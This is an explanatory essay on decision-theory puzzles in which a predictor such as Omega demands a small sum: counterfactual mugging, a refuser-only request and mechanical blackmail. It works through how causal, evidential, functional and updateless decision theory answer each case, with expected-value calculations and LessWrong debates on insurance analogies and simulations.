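# Paying a predictor who demands a small sum: the "Omega mugging"

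## What is the predictor asking for, and what is it predicting?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, and some of its thought experiments involve a being that predicts people's choices and then asks them for money. In the simplest version, the being asks you for $100. You trust it completely and have good reason to. It tells you that paying will change nothing from then on, except that you will have $100 less. It also says that it has predicted what you would do if it asked, and that this prediction is related to how it treats you. The question is whether a rational person should pay.

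"Omega mugging" is a loose phrase with no agreed definition. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a case in which a coin toss decides whether the predictor asks you for money at all. "Counterfactual mugging" is now the settled name there for this case and some close relatives, such as one that replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a blackmailer who is extraordinarily good at predicting people, and calls the case "mechanical blackmail" without using the name Omega. All of these predictors demand a comparatively small sum, but they choose their targets by different rules, so it is safer to identify a case by its rule than by its name.

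### Omega and its accuracy

Omega is the usual predictor in this literature. LessWrong's wiki defines it as a hypothetical super-intelligent being that is sometimes a perfect predictor and sometimes an almost perfect one. A longer, half-joking LessWrong entry calls it an "alien philosopher-troll" that has made no known errors in hundreds of experiments. In that entry, Omega has never lied about how an experiment works or left out an important feature, and it deals with each person only once. It uses neither time travel nor mind control, and it cares about human life only as material for its experiments.

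Most of these habits rule out an easy answer. If Omega might be lying, you could refuse on the ground that the demand is a swindle. If it might come back, you could pay as an investment in the next round. The entry also stipulates that Omega's models of people have no experiences, so you can't reason that you may be the model and that paying now will earn the real you a reward. Omega is also indifferent, trying neither to help you nor to ruin you, so there is no point in pleading with it.

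Omega appears most often in Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Robert Nozick, writing in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that you would take only that box. By the time you choose, she has left and the contents are fixed. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, her past predictions were right 99% of the time. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay from the same circle of writers, the predictor is Omega, which has been right 100 times out of 100.

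The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate for people who take only the opaque box to end up richer, on average, than people who take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the predictor is wrong in a small percentage of cases, people who take only the opaque box can still expect close to $1,000,000. If the predictor is right with probability p about everyone, people who take one box average p × $1,000,000, and people who take both average (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first amount is larger when p is above 50.05%, which is barely better than guessing. This comparison doesn't settle which group chose well.

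LessWrong's *Perfect Predictor* reports that people have objected to perfect prediction on the basis of quantum uncertainty, ordinary experience and free will. But the predictor doesn't have to be perfect, and one who is right 60% of the time breaks no law of physics. This answers much of the complaint that the subject depends on an impossible being. How much accuracy a problem needs depends on its stakes, and each of the muggings has its own threshold.

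### What the forecast is about

Omega predicts what you would do if it asked, which may differ from what you say you would do or sincerely intend to do. Someone who swears that she would pay but would find an excuse when the moment came counts as a refuser. Someone who would hand over the money out of nerves counts as a payer, even if he thinks that paying is idiotic. Your standing tendency to pay or refuse, which is what Omega reads, is usually called your disposition.

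Omega doesn't care about your reasons either, and responds only to the choice it predicts. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* contrasts Omega with an imaginary being that rewards people for listing their options in English and taking the last one in alphabetical order, and gives nothing to anyone who makes the same choice for other reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same point to defend Newcomb's problem as a fair test, since anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

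Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the predictor forecasts your choice by building some representation of you, which might be a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation, and using it to work out what you will do. They compare you and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although no signal passes between them. A fault in either calculator would weaken this inference but not destroy it.

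Omega predicts what you would do, so you can change its prediction only by changing what you would do. Nesov mentions that you could sign a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse to give Omega its $100. Such a contract would get most refusers to pay, which an unenforced vow would not. But in Nesov's case you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign anything and Omega has already read the disposition you have.

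The sentence "if Omega asks, she pays" is meant counterfactually. Omega predicts what she would do if asked, though it may never ask her. Under certain rules Omega never asks some people, and formal logic would count the sentence as true of each of them, making them all payers. Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* warns that it can be unclear what Omega is predicting when the situation is consistent only under certain conditions, and this problem arises more than once in the muggings.

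One might assess either an act or a policy. An act is what you do on one occasion. A policy is a rule that fixes what you do in every situation you might meet, including those that never occur. In a mugging you have a choice to make only when the demand comes, so the two simple policies are to pay if asked and to refuse if asked. These are easy to confuse with the acts of paying and refusing. Once Omega is standing in front of you, the act of paying only transfers money from you to Omega. But people whose policy is to pay also differ from refusers in what Omega predicted about them, and therefore in how Omega treated them before they knew anything about it.

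It also matters when you weigh the options. Judging ex ante means weighing them before you learn whether the demand will come, and judging ex post means weighing them afterwards. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that anyone who can bind herself in advance to pay in the coin-toss case should do so, but they disagree about whether someone who did not bind herself should pay when asked.

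### Three rules for making the demand

In the coin-toss case, called counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on tails.

In the refuser-only request, Omega gives $1,000 to everyone it predicts would pay $100 if asked, and it asks for the $100 only from the people it predicts would refuse. Omega does not flip a coin in this version.

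The payer-only threat is Yudkowsky and Soares' mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information damaging to you both, at a cost of $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running she cannot stop it, and only a payment of $1,000 from you within 24 hours will. She would like the money and has no wish to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she forecasts that you would pay. (Whether it matters that this is a threat, where the other two cases involve a request, is a separate question.)

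The table shows what happens to each kind of person if the predictor is never wrong. A payer is someone who would pay if they received the demand, and a refuser is someone who would not.

| Demand rule | What the predictor does | Payer | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Tails: asks for $100. Heads: gives $10,000 to those who would have paid on tails | Loses $100 on tails, gains $10,000 on heads; +$4,950 on average | $0 on tails, $0 on heads |
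| Refuser-only request | Asks predicted refusers for $100; gives predicted payers $1,000 | Never hears the request; +$1,000 | Hears the request and keeps the $100; $0 |
| Payer-only threat | Threatens predicted payers with a $1,000,000 loss unless they pay $1,000; leaves predicted refusers alone | Receives the threat and pays; −$1,000 | Never receives the threat; $0 |

No one ever pays the $100 under the refuser-only request, because the predictor asks only people who will refuse. No one ever loses the $1,000,000 under the payer-only threat. The coin-toss case is the only one of these cases in which payers regularly hand over money and get nothing back.

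All the figures in the table are ex ante. Once the demand has arrived, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing in both the coin-toss case and the refuser-only request. Under the threat, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. In all three cases, the option that goes with more money ex ante goes with less money ex post. Without this reversal there would be little to argue about. Paying under the refuser-only request or refusing under the threat would also prove a perfect predictor wrong, which is a good reason to study predictors who sometimes err.

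### Four theories of choice

Four decision theories supply most of the answers that people give, and Newcomb's problem is the usual place to see how they work.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act that you now expect to have the best causal effects. Your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains, so a follower of CDT takes both.

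Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that it would be the best news to learn you had done, given what you now believe. Learning that you had taken only the opaque box would be excellent news, because the box would then almost certainly contain the million. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, you choose the output of your decision procedure that gives the best results, counting its effects everywhere someone runs or predicts that procedure. The predictor's model of you is one such place, so you imagine the forecast changing with your choice, and you take one box.

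Under updateless decision theory (UDT), you follow the policy that looked best before you learned what situation you are in. Before the predictor made her forecast, the expected payoff was about a million dollars for a policy of taking one box and about eleven thousand for taking both, so a follower of UDT takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat CDT, EDT and FDT as rules for maximising expected utility. A follower of any of them multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the largest total. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. A follower of CDT uses the same probability q that the opaque box is full for both options. One box is then worth q × $1,000,000 to her and two boxes are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever q is. A follower of EDT puts the probability that the box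 is full at 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes both. That gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one box, against 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for two. A follower of FDT gets the same two figures by asking what the predictor would have forecast if her decision procedure had produced the other choice.

In Yudkowsky and Soares' notation, V is the value of the outcome, a is an act and x is what the agent has observed. An EDT agent maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a), the expected value given that she has seen x and does a. A CDT agent maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). The "do" operator sets the act directly and changes only what the act causes, which removes the link between the act and the earlier forecast. An FDT agent maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where P is her probability distribution and G is her map of what depends on what. She sets the output of her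 procedure on the input x, and everything that depends on that output changes with it, including the forecast.

A follower of CDT can see that people who take one box get rich. If she could bind herself to taking one box before the predictor examined her, she would, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* reports that causal decision theorists agree on this. But they deny that it gives her any reason to leave the $1,000 behind once the predictor has gone.

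Newcomb's problem does not show every difference among the four theories, because you observe nothing relevant before you choose. In a mugging, you observe the demand. CDT and EDT agents update their beliefs on it and then compare their options. An FDT agent uses it to identify which output it is choosing, namely what its decision procedure does on receiving a demand. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy from its standpoint before the demand and then does what that policy prescribes. Yudkowsky and Soares say they also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, though as far as they can tell this makes a difference only in some dilemmas with several agents.

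## Should you pay if a coin toss decided that you would be asked?

In Nesov's problem, the coin has already landed tails when Omega asks you for $100. Omega would have given you $10,000 on heads if you were someone who would pay on tails.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, which rules out one reason to pay the $100. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and a payer who believed this might say she was paying to benefit a version of herself who saw heads. But Nesov's coin lands the same way in practically every branch, so practically no branch contains such a version of her.

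The idea is older than the name. A comment under Nesov's post quotes a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In von Korff's version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar, to whom she may give a penny, or a god each day. The god gives her a gold coin if and only if she would have given a penny had she met a beggar instead. Von Korff proposed that you should plan all your future decisions to maximise your expected utility as you see it now, then stick to the plan. A traveller who does this gives the penny. Easwaran found that odd, because a purely self-interested person who has met a beggar seems to have no reason to give. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) at first credited a version with a price of $1,000 to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, but then corrected himself, saying that Nesov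 had invented it independently and that Drescher's dilemma was a related one with a transparent box.

Von Korff remarked that if this were the only way to get food, people would notice that the generous were doing well, and generosity would spread. That is probably true, but someone who refuses to pay can accept it, since it only predicts which habit would catch on. The traveller also faces her choice every day, so it is easy to see the penny as an investment. LessWrong's wiki entry, also called *Counterfactual Mugging*, reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of life and often asked such questions. Even a follower of CDT would apparently pay in a repeated game, to improve her chances in the next round. She would not have this motive in Nesov's case, where she meets Omega only once.

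### What paying is worth before the toss

Suppose Omega is never wrong. Before the toss, a payer has an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, which is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. A refuser neither pays nor receives anything, so paying is the better policy.

Now suppose that Omega is right with probability p, about payers and refusers alike. Its mistakes matter only on heads, because on tails it asks everyone. On heads, a payer gets the $10,000 with probability p. A refuser gets it with probability 1 − p, when Omega mistakes her for a payer. The averages are:

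- Payer: ½ × p × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $5,000p − $50
- Refuser: ½ × (1 − p) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000p

Payers average more than refusers when p, the chance that Omega predicts correctly, is above 50.5%. If Omega is right 60% of the time, payers average $2,950 and refusers $2,000. If Omega is only guessing, payers average $50 less than refusers.

For a price c and a reward R, the threshold is ½ + c/(2R), so it gets closer to 50% as the reward grows relative to the price. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) has a version with a price of $1 and a reward of $10, for which Omega would need an accuracy of 55%. (All these sums leave out the chance of meeting a predictor who rewards refusers instead.)

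The same structure can also arise without Omega. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they call equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The game is played only once. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his honest opinion, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

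If Alice shows a low card, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever it is. If she never shows her card, Bob has to say one half, and she loses 25 cents either way. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, and never showing costs her 25 cents. When Alice hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents to follow a policy that would have helped her if the card had been high, much as Nesov's payer gives up $100 to follow one that would have helped if the coin had landed heads. The card game makes it hard to dismiss the problem as a puzzle about impossible beings, since card players do try to predict each other, though seldom as well as Bob does.

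### What each theory recommends after the toss

By the time you choose, you know the coin landed tails. In Yudkowsky and Soares' formulas, followers of CDT and EDT both condition on what they have observed, so they count only the outcomes on tails. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so both refuse.

A follower of EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so it may be surprising that she refuses to pay Omega. Paying would still be good evidence that Omega regards her as a payer, but Omega's opinion of her is worth nothing once the coin has landed tails. Something similar happens in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain that once she can see the million, her choice gives her no more information about it, so she takes both boxes.

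It is less obvious what a follower of FDT does, because Yudkowsky and Soares never discuss Nesov's problem in their paper. Their formula does not condition on the observation x, which here is "Omega has asked me for $100", so she still gives heads a probability of one half. If she sets the output to "pay", she loses $100 on tails, and on heads Omega predicts that she would have paid and gives her $10,000. This is worth $4,950 on average, while setting the output to "refuse" is worth $0, so she pays.

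FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it does recommend paying, although one line in their paper suggests otherwise. When they apply FDT to the transparent boxes, they add "OBS = full" to the formula, as if the agent conditioned on seeing a full box. An agent who did the same in Nesov's problem would count only tails, and would refuse. The extra condition is probably a slip, because they value taking one box at $990,000 plus a small amount for the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and the box is empty. An agent who had conditioned on a full box would give those cases no weight. They also write that their FDT agent "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution".

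MacDermott and his co-authors read FDT the same way. In their version, the agent chooses a decision rule without conditioning on anything she has observed, a property known as "updatelessness". They argue that this property, not FDT's unusual notion of causation, makes a follower of FDT take one box when both are transparent. An updateless version of CDT would recommend one box too. The same reasoning applies to Nesov's problem, which is why *Achilles Heels* makes CDT's answer depend on whether the agent is "updateful" or "updateless".

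The agent's choice depends on whether she has updated P, her probability distribution, on the result of the toss. If she has, heads already has probability zero when she applies the same formula, and she refuses. She pays only if P still describes how things looked before the toss. In 2009 Yudkowsky thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but he had no general theory that produced it. LessWrong's wiki lists the answer of timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of his related to FDT, as unclear.

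A follower of UDT pays, because she picks her policy using the probabilities from before the toss. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls this "policy selection" and describes it as the first of two ideas behind the UDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

Demski and Garrabrant like the way UDT handles the card game, but they warn that UDT only makes sense if your earlier self could foresee every situation you might meet. In Nesov's problem, your earlier self had never heard of the coin-toss game. You can ask what she would have planned if she had thought of it, but she made no plan.

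### Is paying like buying insurance?

Most people who insure their houses pay every year and never make a claim. In one argument on LessWrong, an insurer says to you, "If I had found out that your house was going to burn down this year, I would have given you $300,000. It isn't going to. But I would only have planned to help someone who pays $1,000 in safe years, so please pay." Nobody can be a payer only when the coin lands heads, just as nobody can hold insurance only in the years when there is a fire. At these prices, insurance is worth buying if the chance of a fire is above 1 in 300, and hardly anyone thinks a homeowner with such a policy is irrational.

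Nesov objected that when you buy insurance, you still think your house might burn down, whereas when Omega asks you for $100, you already know how the coin landed. The strange part of the problem is the suggestion that you should act on probabilities you have since revised, which ordinary insurance doesn't involve. The defender replied that homeowners don't regret their premiums after a safe year, so they too set aside what they have learned.

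Nesov has the stronger argument here. Not regretting a purchase is different from being willing to make it now. Someone who knew on 1 January that there would be no fire would not buy insurance for the year. If an insurer asked for that year's premium on 31 December, a person who had never signed a contract would refuse to pay. Omega's request is like that one. The analogy gives you a reason to adopt, before the toss, a policy of paying, but people who refuse to pay Omega already accept that.

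A story from the comments on Nesov's post comes closer. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of which will win. You aren't there, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for his $100. Some readers said they would owe it to him, even though the draw is over and they got nothing. But as another reader pointed out, Bob is a friend, and paying him back is an investment in the friendship. He also spent $100 for you, whereas Omega spent nothing.

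### A version in which payers always end up richer

In Nesov's problem, someone who refuses Omega's request can point out that she is $100 better off than a payer would be. She can't say this in a symmetric version, where Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. The table shows what you end up with if Omega is never wrong.

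| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on either result | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays is certain to end up with $9,900, and someone who never pays with nothing. The contributor who came up with this version said he couldn't think of a case in which the person who never pays is certain to do better. He took this as a sign that it is more rational to care about what would have happened to you if the coin had landed the other way.

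The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma between the you who sees heads and the you who sees tails. If the coin has landed heads, refusing leaves you $100 richer than paying, whatever you would have done on tails. A follower of CDT therefore refuses on heads, and by the same reasoning she would refuse on tails, so she gets nothing.

A follower of EDT may do better. If paying on heads raises her probability that she would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point, the expected gain is more than $100, and she pays. One reply in the discussion correctly noted that the two versions of her have seen different results, so their choices needn't match. Still, it would be odd if the name of the side that landed up mattered so much to her that her choice on heads gave her almost no evidence about her choice on tails.

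In Nesov's original problem, paying can't bring her this kind of good news, because she can no longer receive a reward once the coin has landed tails. She can therefore pay in the symmetric version and refuse in the original without contradicting herself. Another participant thought it would be an unprincipled fudge to care about the coin's other result only in cases that resemble a prisoner's dilemma. But a follower of EDT doesn't need to care about it in either case, because in both she considers only the money she can still receive. So the symmetric version adds to the trouble that CDT already has with Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't show that you should give Omega $100 when you can get nothing in return.

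### Could you be Omega's simulation?

Omega could predict what you would do on tails by simulating you. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega runs a conscious simulation of you in which it says that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. When you hear the request, you can't tell whether you are the real person on tails or the simulated one on heads. If you think these are equally likely, paying is as likely to lose you $100 as to earn the real you $10,000, so the expected gain is again $4,950. Even a follower of CDT could accept this reasoning, because paying inside the simulation would cause Omega to hand over the reward.

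The argument needs several assumptions that Nesov doesn't make. Omega might predict you without simulating you, and writers usually stipulate that its models have no experiences. Omega is also supposed to be honest, but it would be telling a conscious simulation that the coin had landed tails when it had landed heads. And the simulated you would have to care about what happens to the real you, even though the simulation would get none of the money.

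Counting the copies also causes a problem. Suppose the price is $101, the reward is $100, and on heads Omega runs two simulations of you. Three beings might now hear the request, and two of them are simulations, so you might conclude that you are simulated with probability 2/3. Paying then seems to be worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. But the policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $101, a loss of 50 cents. If you played this game many times and followed this reasoning, you would pay each time and steadily lose money.

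The argument mistakenly counts the same $100 twice, once for each simulation. A defender of the argument conceded this and suggested that both simulations have to pay to earn the $100 once. If each counts only half of the reward, paying is worth 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −33 cents, so you refuse. With n simulations, paying is worth −$1/(n + 1), which is negative for every n. Dividing the credit correctly therefore gives the same answer as comparing policies before the toss, however many simulations there are.

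A further case raises doubts about whether the simulation matters. Suppose Omega predicts you without making a conscious simulation, but your penniless friend Bill makes one whenever the coin lands heads, and has it hear the same request. You might now be Bill's simulation. But Bill has no influence over Omega, so his simulation can't cause Omega to pay. Someone who relied on the simulation argument said he would refuse here. His critic answered that if Omega is perfect, whatever Bill's simulation does will match the forecast, so if you are the simulation and you pay, you can be sure that the real you has won. If that counts as a reason to pay, it comes from the match between your choice and the forecast, and you had that reason before Bill did anything.

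### From Psy-Kosh's problem to Nesov's

In July 2026 a LessWrong contributor argued that Nesov's problem is a limiting case of Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that you are one observer and not another, and it often involves copies of people. Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong user, showed that the same difficulty arises with ordinary people in separate rooms.

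An extreme version involves a million people and a coin with a 1-in-1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, Omega asks all of them to name a side of the coin. On tails, it picks one person at random and asks only her. Omega destroys the world unless everyone it asks names the side that landed up. If Omega asks you, you should think heads about 1,000 times likelier than tails, because you were certain to be asked on heads and had a one-in-a-million chance of being asked on tails. But if everyone acts on that thought and answers "heads", humanity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of surviving, compared with 999 in 1,000 if everyone answers "tails".

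The 2026 argument uses smaller numbers. Ten copies of you share one bank account. If a fair coin lands tails, nine of them get a green marble, and if it lands heads, one does. Omega then offers those with marbles a single transaction, in which the account loses $1 if the coin landed tails and gains $5 if it landed heads. Before the toss, the policy of accepting is worth ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2. Once you find that you have a marble, you are 90% sure of tails, and accepting seems to be worth 0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.40. If you all refuse for that reason, you give up $2 on average.

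In the next variant, all ten copies get marbles on tails and none do on heads. Anyone with a marble then knows the coin landed tails, as you do in Nesov's problem, and on heads Omega has to decide what to do by predicting what you would have said. The policy of accepting is still worth $2. The argument is that if accepting was right with nine marbles, it should still be right with ten.

A refuser can answer that the −$0.40 was a miscalculation. On tails, nine copies jointly cause one loss of $1, so each should count only a ninth of it, just as the simulations had to share the credit for one reward. Accepting is then worth 0.1 × $5 − 0.9 × $1/9 = $0.40, so you accept even though you have fully updated on having a marble. This method gives the right answer for any number of marbles up to nine. But with ten, you count a tenth of a $1 loss and no gain, which comes to −$0.10, so you refuse.

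The change of answer at the last marble may seem suspicious, because with a million copies that marble would make only a one-in-a-million difference to your chance of being asked on heads, and no difference to the value of the policy. But until then there was always a copy on heads whose acceptance brought in the $5, and afterwards there is only a forecast. If you think a forecast of your choice should count as much as a choice you actually make, you should go on accepting, and you should pay Omega. The argument gives a refuser no reason to think so. It does show that the quick way of updating goes wrong even when heads is still possible, so she can't defend herself simply by saying that one should act on one's current probabilities.

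### The case for refusing

Someone who refuses to pay can agree that paying was the better policy by $4,950, and that she would have signed a contract to pay if someone had offered her one before the toss. She can also agree that being a refuser would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But she claims that none of this matters now, because the coin landed tails and she will never meet Omega again. Paying would make her $100 poorer and change nothing else.

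The case for refusing to pay is stronger than the case for taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, because people who take one box get a million dollars, while people who pay Omega get nothing in return. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* defends taking one box with the principle that rational agents should win, whatever method of reasoning it takes. After the toss, a refuser can say that keeping the $100 is winning, and that only attachment to a method of reasoning would lead anyone to hand it over. Nesov ended his description of the problem by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning.

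A payer might say that she cares about the version of herself who would have seen heads. She is free to care about that person, who doesn't exist. But the problem is about what someone should do if they want only to have as much money as possible in the actual world.

Paying may also seem more reasonable than it is because $100 is so little. Suppose Omega asks to cut off your hand, and would have saved your life if the coin had landed heads. Agreeing to this in advance has the better expected outcome, just as agreeing to pay does, but it is much harder to believe that you should hold out your hand after the coin has landed tails. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader asked what you would do if Omega wanted you to murder 15 people. Another thought such examples were useless, because it is more likely that you have gone insane than that you have met Omega. A third called that a dodge,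 since one can still ask what you should do if you are sane. Murder raises moral objections that have nothing to do with the coin, so losing a hand is the fairer test.

The payer's best answer is that, before the toss, the refuser herself would have wanted to stop reasoning as she does. Whether that gives her a reason to pay after the toss is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when a digit of pi replaces the coin.

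If you can't decide who is right, you might pay to be on the safe side. Suppose you give probability q to the view that you should go by the value of the policy. Paying is then worth q × $4,950 − (1 − q) × $100, which is positive if q is above about 2%. But the $4,950 is an average from before the toss, and this calculation weighs it against the $100 in your pocket as if you could still gain it, which refusers deny.

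## Should you pay if only people predicted to refuse are asked?

A LessWrong user called Bongo described this case under the name "extremely counterfactual mugging". Omega gives $1,000 to people it predicts would pay if asked, and asks only predicted refusers for $100. If it asks you for the money, you have already missed the $1,000, and paying won't get it for you.

### What each policy is worth

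Suppose that Omega is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike. It then gives a payer $1,000 with probability q. With probability 1 − q it mistakes her for a refuser and asks for the $100, and she hands it over. A refuser gets the $1,000 only when Omega mistakes her for a payer. The averages are:

- Payer: q × $1,000 − (1 − q) × $100 = $1,100q − $100
- Refuser: (1 − q) × $1,000

Payers average more than refusers when q is above 11/21, or about 52.4%. If Omega is right 80% of the time, payers average $780 and refusers $200. If Omega is right 99% of the time, payers average $989 and refusers $10. Out of 100 payers, 99 receive $1,000 and one loses $100, while out of 100 refusers, one receives $1,000 by mistake and the rest get nothing.

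A refuser gets $1,000 when Omega wrongly predicts that they will pay, so an Omega that was right only 10% of the time would give $1,000 to nine refusers out of ten. One reader on LessWrong overlooked this. They worked out the payer's average correctly but assumed that refusers always get nothing, which would make paying the better policy at any accuracy above 9.1%.

For a price c and a reward R, the accuracy threshold is (R + c)/(2R + c). With the same price and reward, the coin-toss case would require an accuracy above 55%. The threshold is lower when Omega asks only predicted refusers, because payers then lose money only when Omega makes a mistake.

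As with the coin, followers of CDT and EDT refuse, and followers of UDT and FDT pay. But the reasoning of a follower of FDT is odder here. She asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced "pay" in response to a request. In 99% of cases Omega would have given her the $1,000 without making a request, so she judges her answer mainly by what happens when nobody asks her the question.

### Can you pay a predictor who is never wrong?

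If Omega is never wrong, it never asks anyone who would pay, so you can't be asked and then pay. One reader listed five statements that can't all be true: Omega is trustworthy, it predicts you with certainty, it tells you that it asks only people it predicts will refuse, it asks you, and you pay.

This reader concluded that there was nothing to decide, because Omega has predicted that you won't pay, so you won't. Another reader thought that even someone who decided to pay should expect to fail. Her wallet might be missing, the wind might carry off the money, or she might have a heart attack, since all of these are more likely than Omega making a mistake. In that case, he added, she might as well decide to pay, which he admitted was absurd.

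But a person who reasons "Omega has predicted that I'll refuse, so I'll refuse" is a refuser because she reasons that way, which is why Omega asked her. If she had been inclined to reason differently, she would have had $1,000. Omega made its forecast by working out what she would decide, so the forecast doesn't replace her decision. The reader who saw no decision agreed that it would be right to commit in advance to paying if asked. He objected that the problem, as worded, begins with the request, and a person with that commitment would not have been asked.

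Another complaint was that the problem doesn't say enough about how Omega reasons. Suppose a woman has sworn never to pay, and Omega has resolved to give her $1,000 whatever happens. This Omega knows that it will never ask her. In formal logic, "if she is asked, she pays" is true when nobody asks her, so Omega can give her the reward without breaking its rule. Another Omega, following the same rule, would ask her for $100. If the rule allows both, nobody can say what refusing is worth.

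The usual answer is that "would pay if asked" describes what the agent's decision rule would output if she were asked, even if she never is. Similarly, a computer program may never run one of its functions on the input 1, but there is still a fact about what that function would return for 1. Omega predicts a fact of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues adopt the same reading for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which their predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to one particular observation. This reading avoids circularity because the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, what she sees depends on the prediction, and what she does depends on her rule and what she sees.

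On this reading, two things can happen with the refuser-only request if Omega is perfect. Someone whose rule is to pay gets $1,000 and never hears the request, and someone whose rule is to refuse hears it and refuses. Both outcomes are consistent. I think this answers the complaint about wording, but it doesn't solve the problem facing someone who has just heard the request.

Suppose she knows exactly how she and Omega work. She can prove that if she pays, Omega gave her the $1,000, but she has just learned that it didn't. Assuming that she pays therefore leads to a contradiction, from which she can prove anything, including that paying will make her a billionaire. The defenders of paying said she should treat the request as an input, not as a fact to reason from. In their view, she is the part of a policy that handles the input "Omega asks", and her job is to find the best output for it.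 The objector found this "shady", since she has to believe Omega when it explains its rules but not when it says it is asking her for money. The defenders had no general test for which of Omega's statements to treat as facts and which as inputs.

Yudkowsky and Soares run into a similar difficulty. A follower of FDT who will refuse has to imagine her procedure producing "pay", which is mathematically impossible. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They also think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture that may be false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why they need an impossibility at all. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays in this situation, which is possible, since such agents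 exist. His suggestion removes the false mathematics but doesn't resolve the present difficulty, because a perfect Omega never asks agents who pay.

The other theories avoid the problem, but each has a drawback. When a follower of CDT considers paying, she imagines changing her act but not the forecast, so she imagines that a perfect predictor was wrong. A follower of EDT who has heard the request gives paying a probability of zero, so under Yudkowsky and Soares' definition she doesn't consider paying.

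She also can't dismiss the request as too unlikely to plan for, because how she would respond determines whether she gets $1,000, even if the request never comes. One participant in the discussion compared the request to finding that a blue tentacle has replaced your left arm. You don't need a good response to the tentacle, though, because it will almost certainly never happen and little depends on what you would do. Omega's request is more like a threat in chess. A player often works out how she would answer a sacrifice, and her opponent sees the answer and doesn't make the sacrifice, so her plan affects the game although she never carries it out. But this comparison covers only plans made beforehand, and the person Omega has asked already faces the request that her plan should have prevented.

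The contradiction arises only if Omega is perfect. If it makes one mistake in a million, a payer can be asked and pay, and the averages above still apply. So the contradiction is a poor reason to prefer a policy of refusing. But if Omega is perfect, advice to pay can help only people who will never be asked for the money.

### Why a simulation changes the problem

Several readers tried to avoid the contradiction by supposing that Omega predicts your choice by simulating you, so that the person hearing the request may be the simulation. This supposition changes Omega's rule for choosing whom to ask, which it did not do in the coin-toss case. To find out whether you would pay, Omega has to ask the simulated you, and if the simulated you is a payer, Omega has asked a payer for money. Omega would have to say that it asks only predicted refusers and its own simulations.

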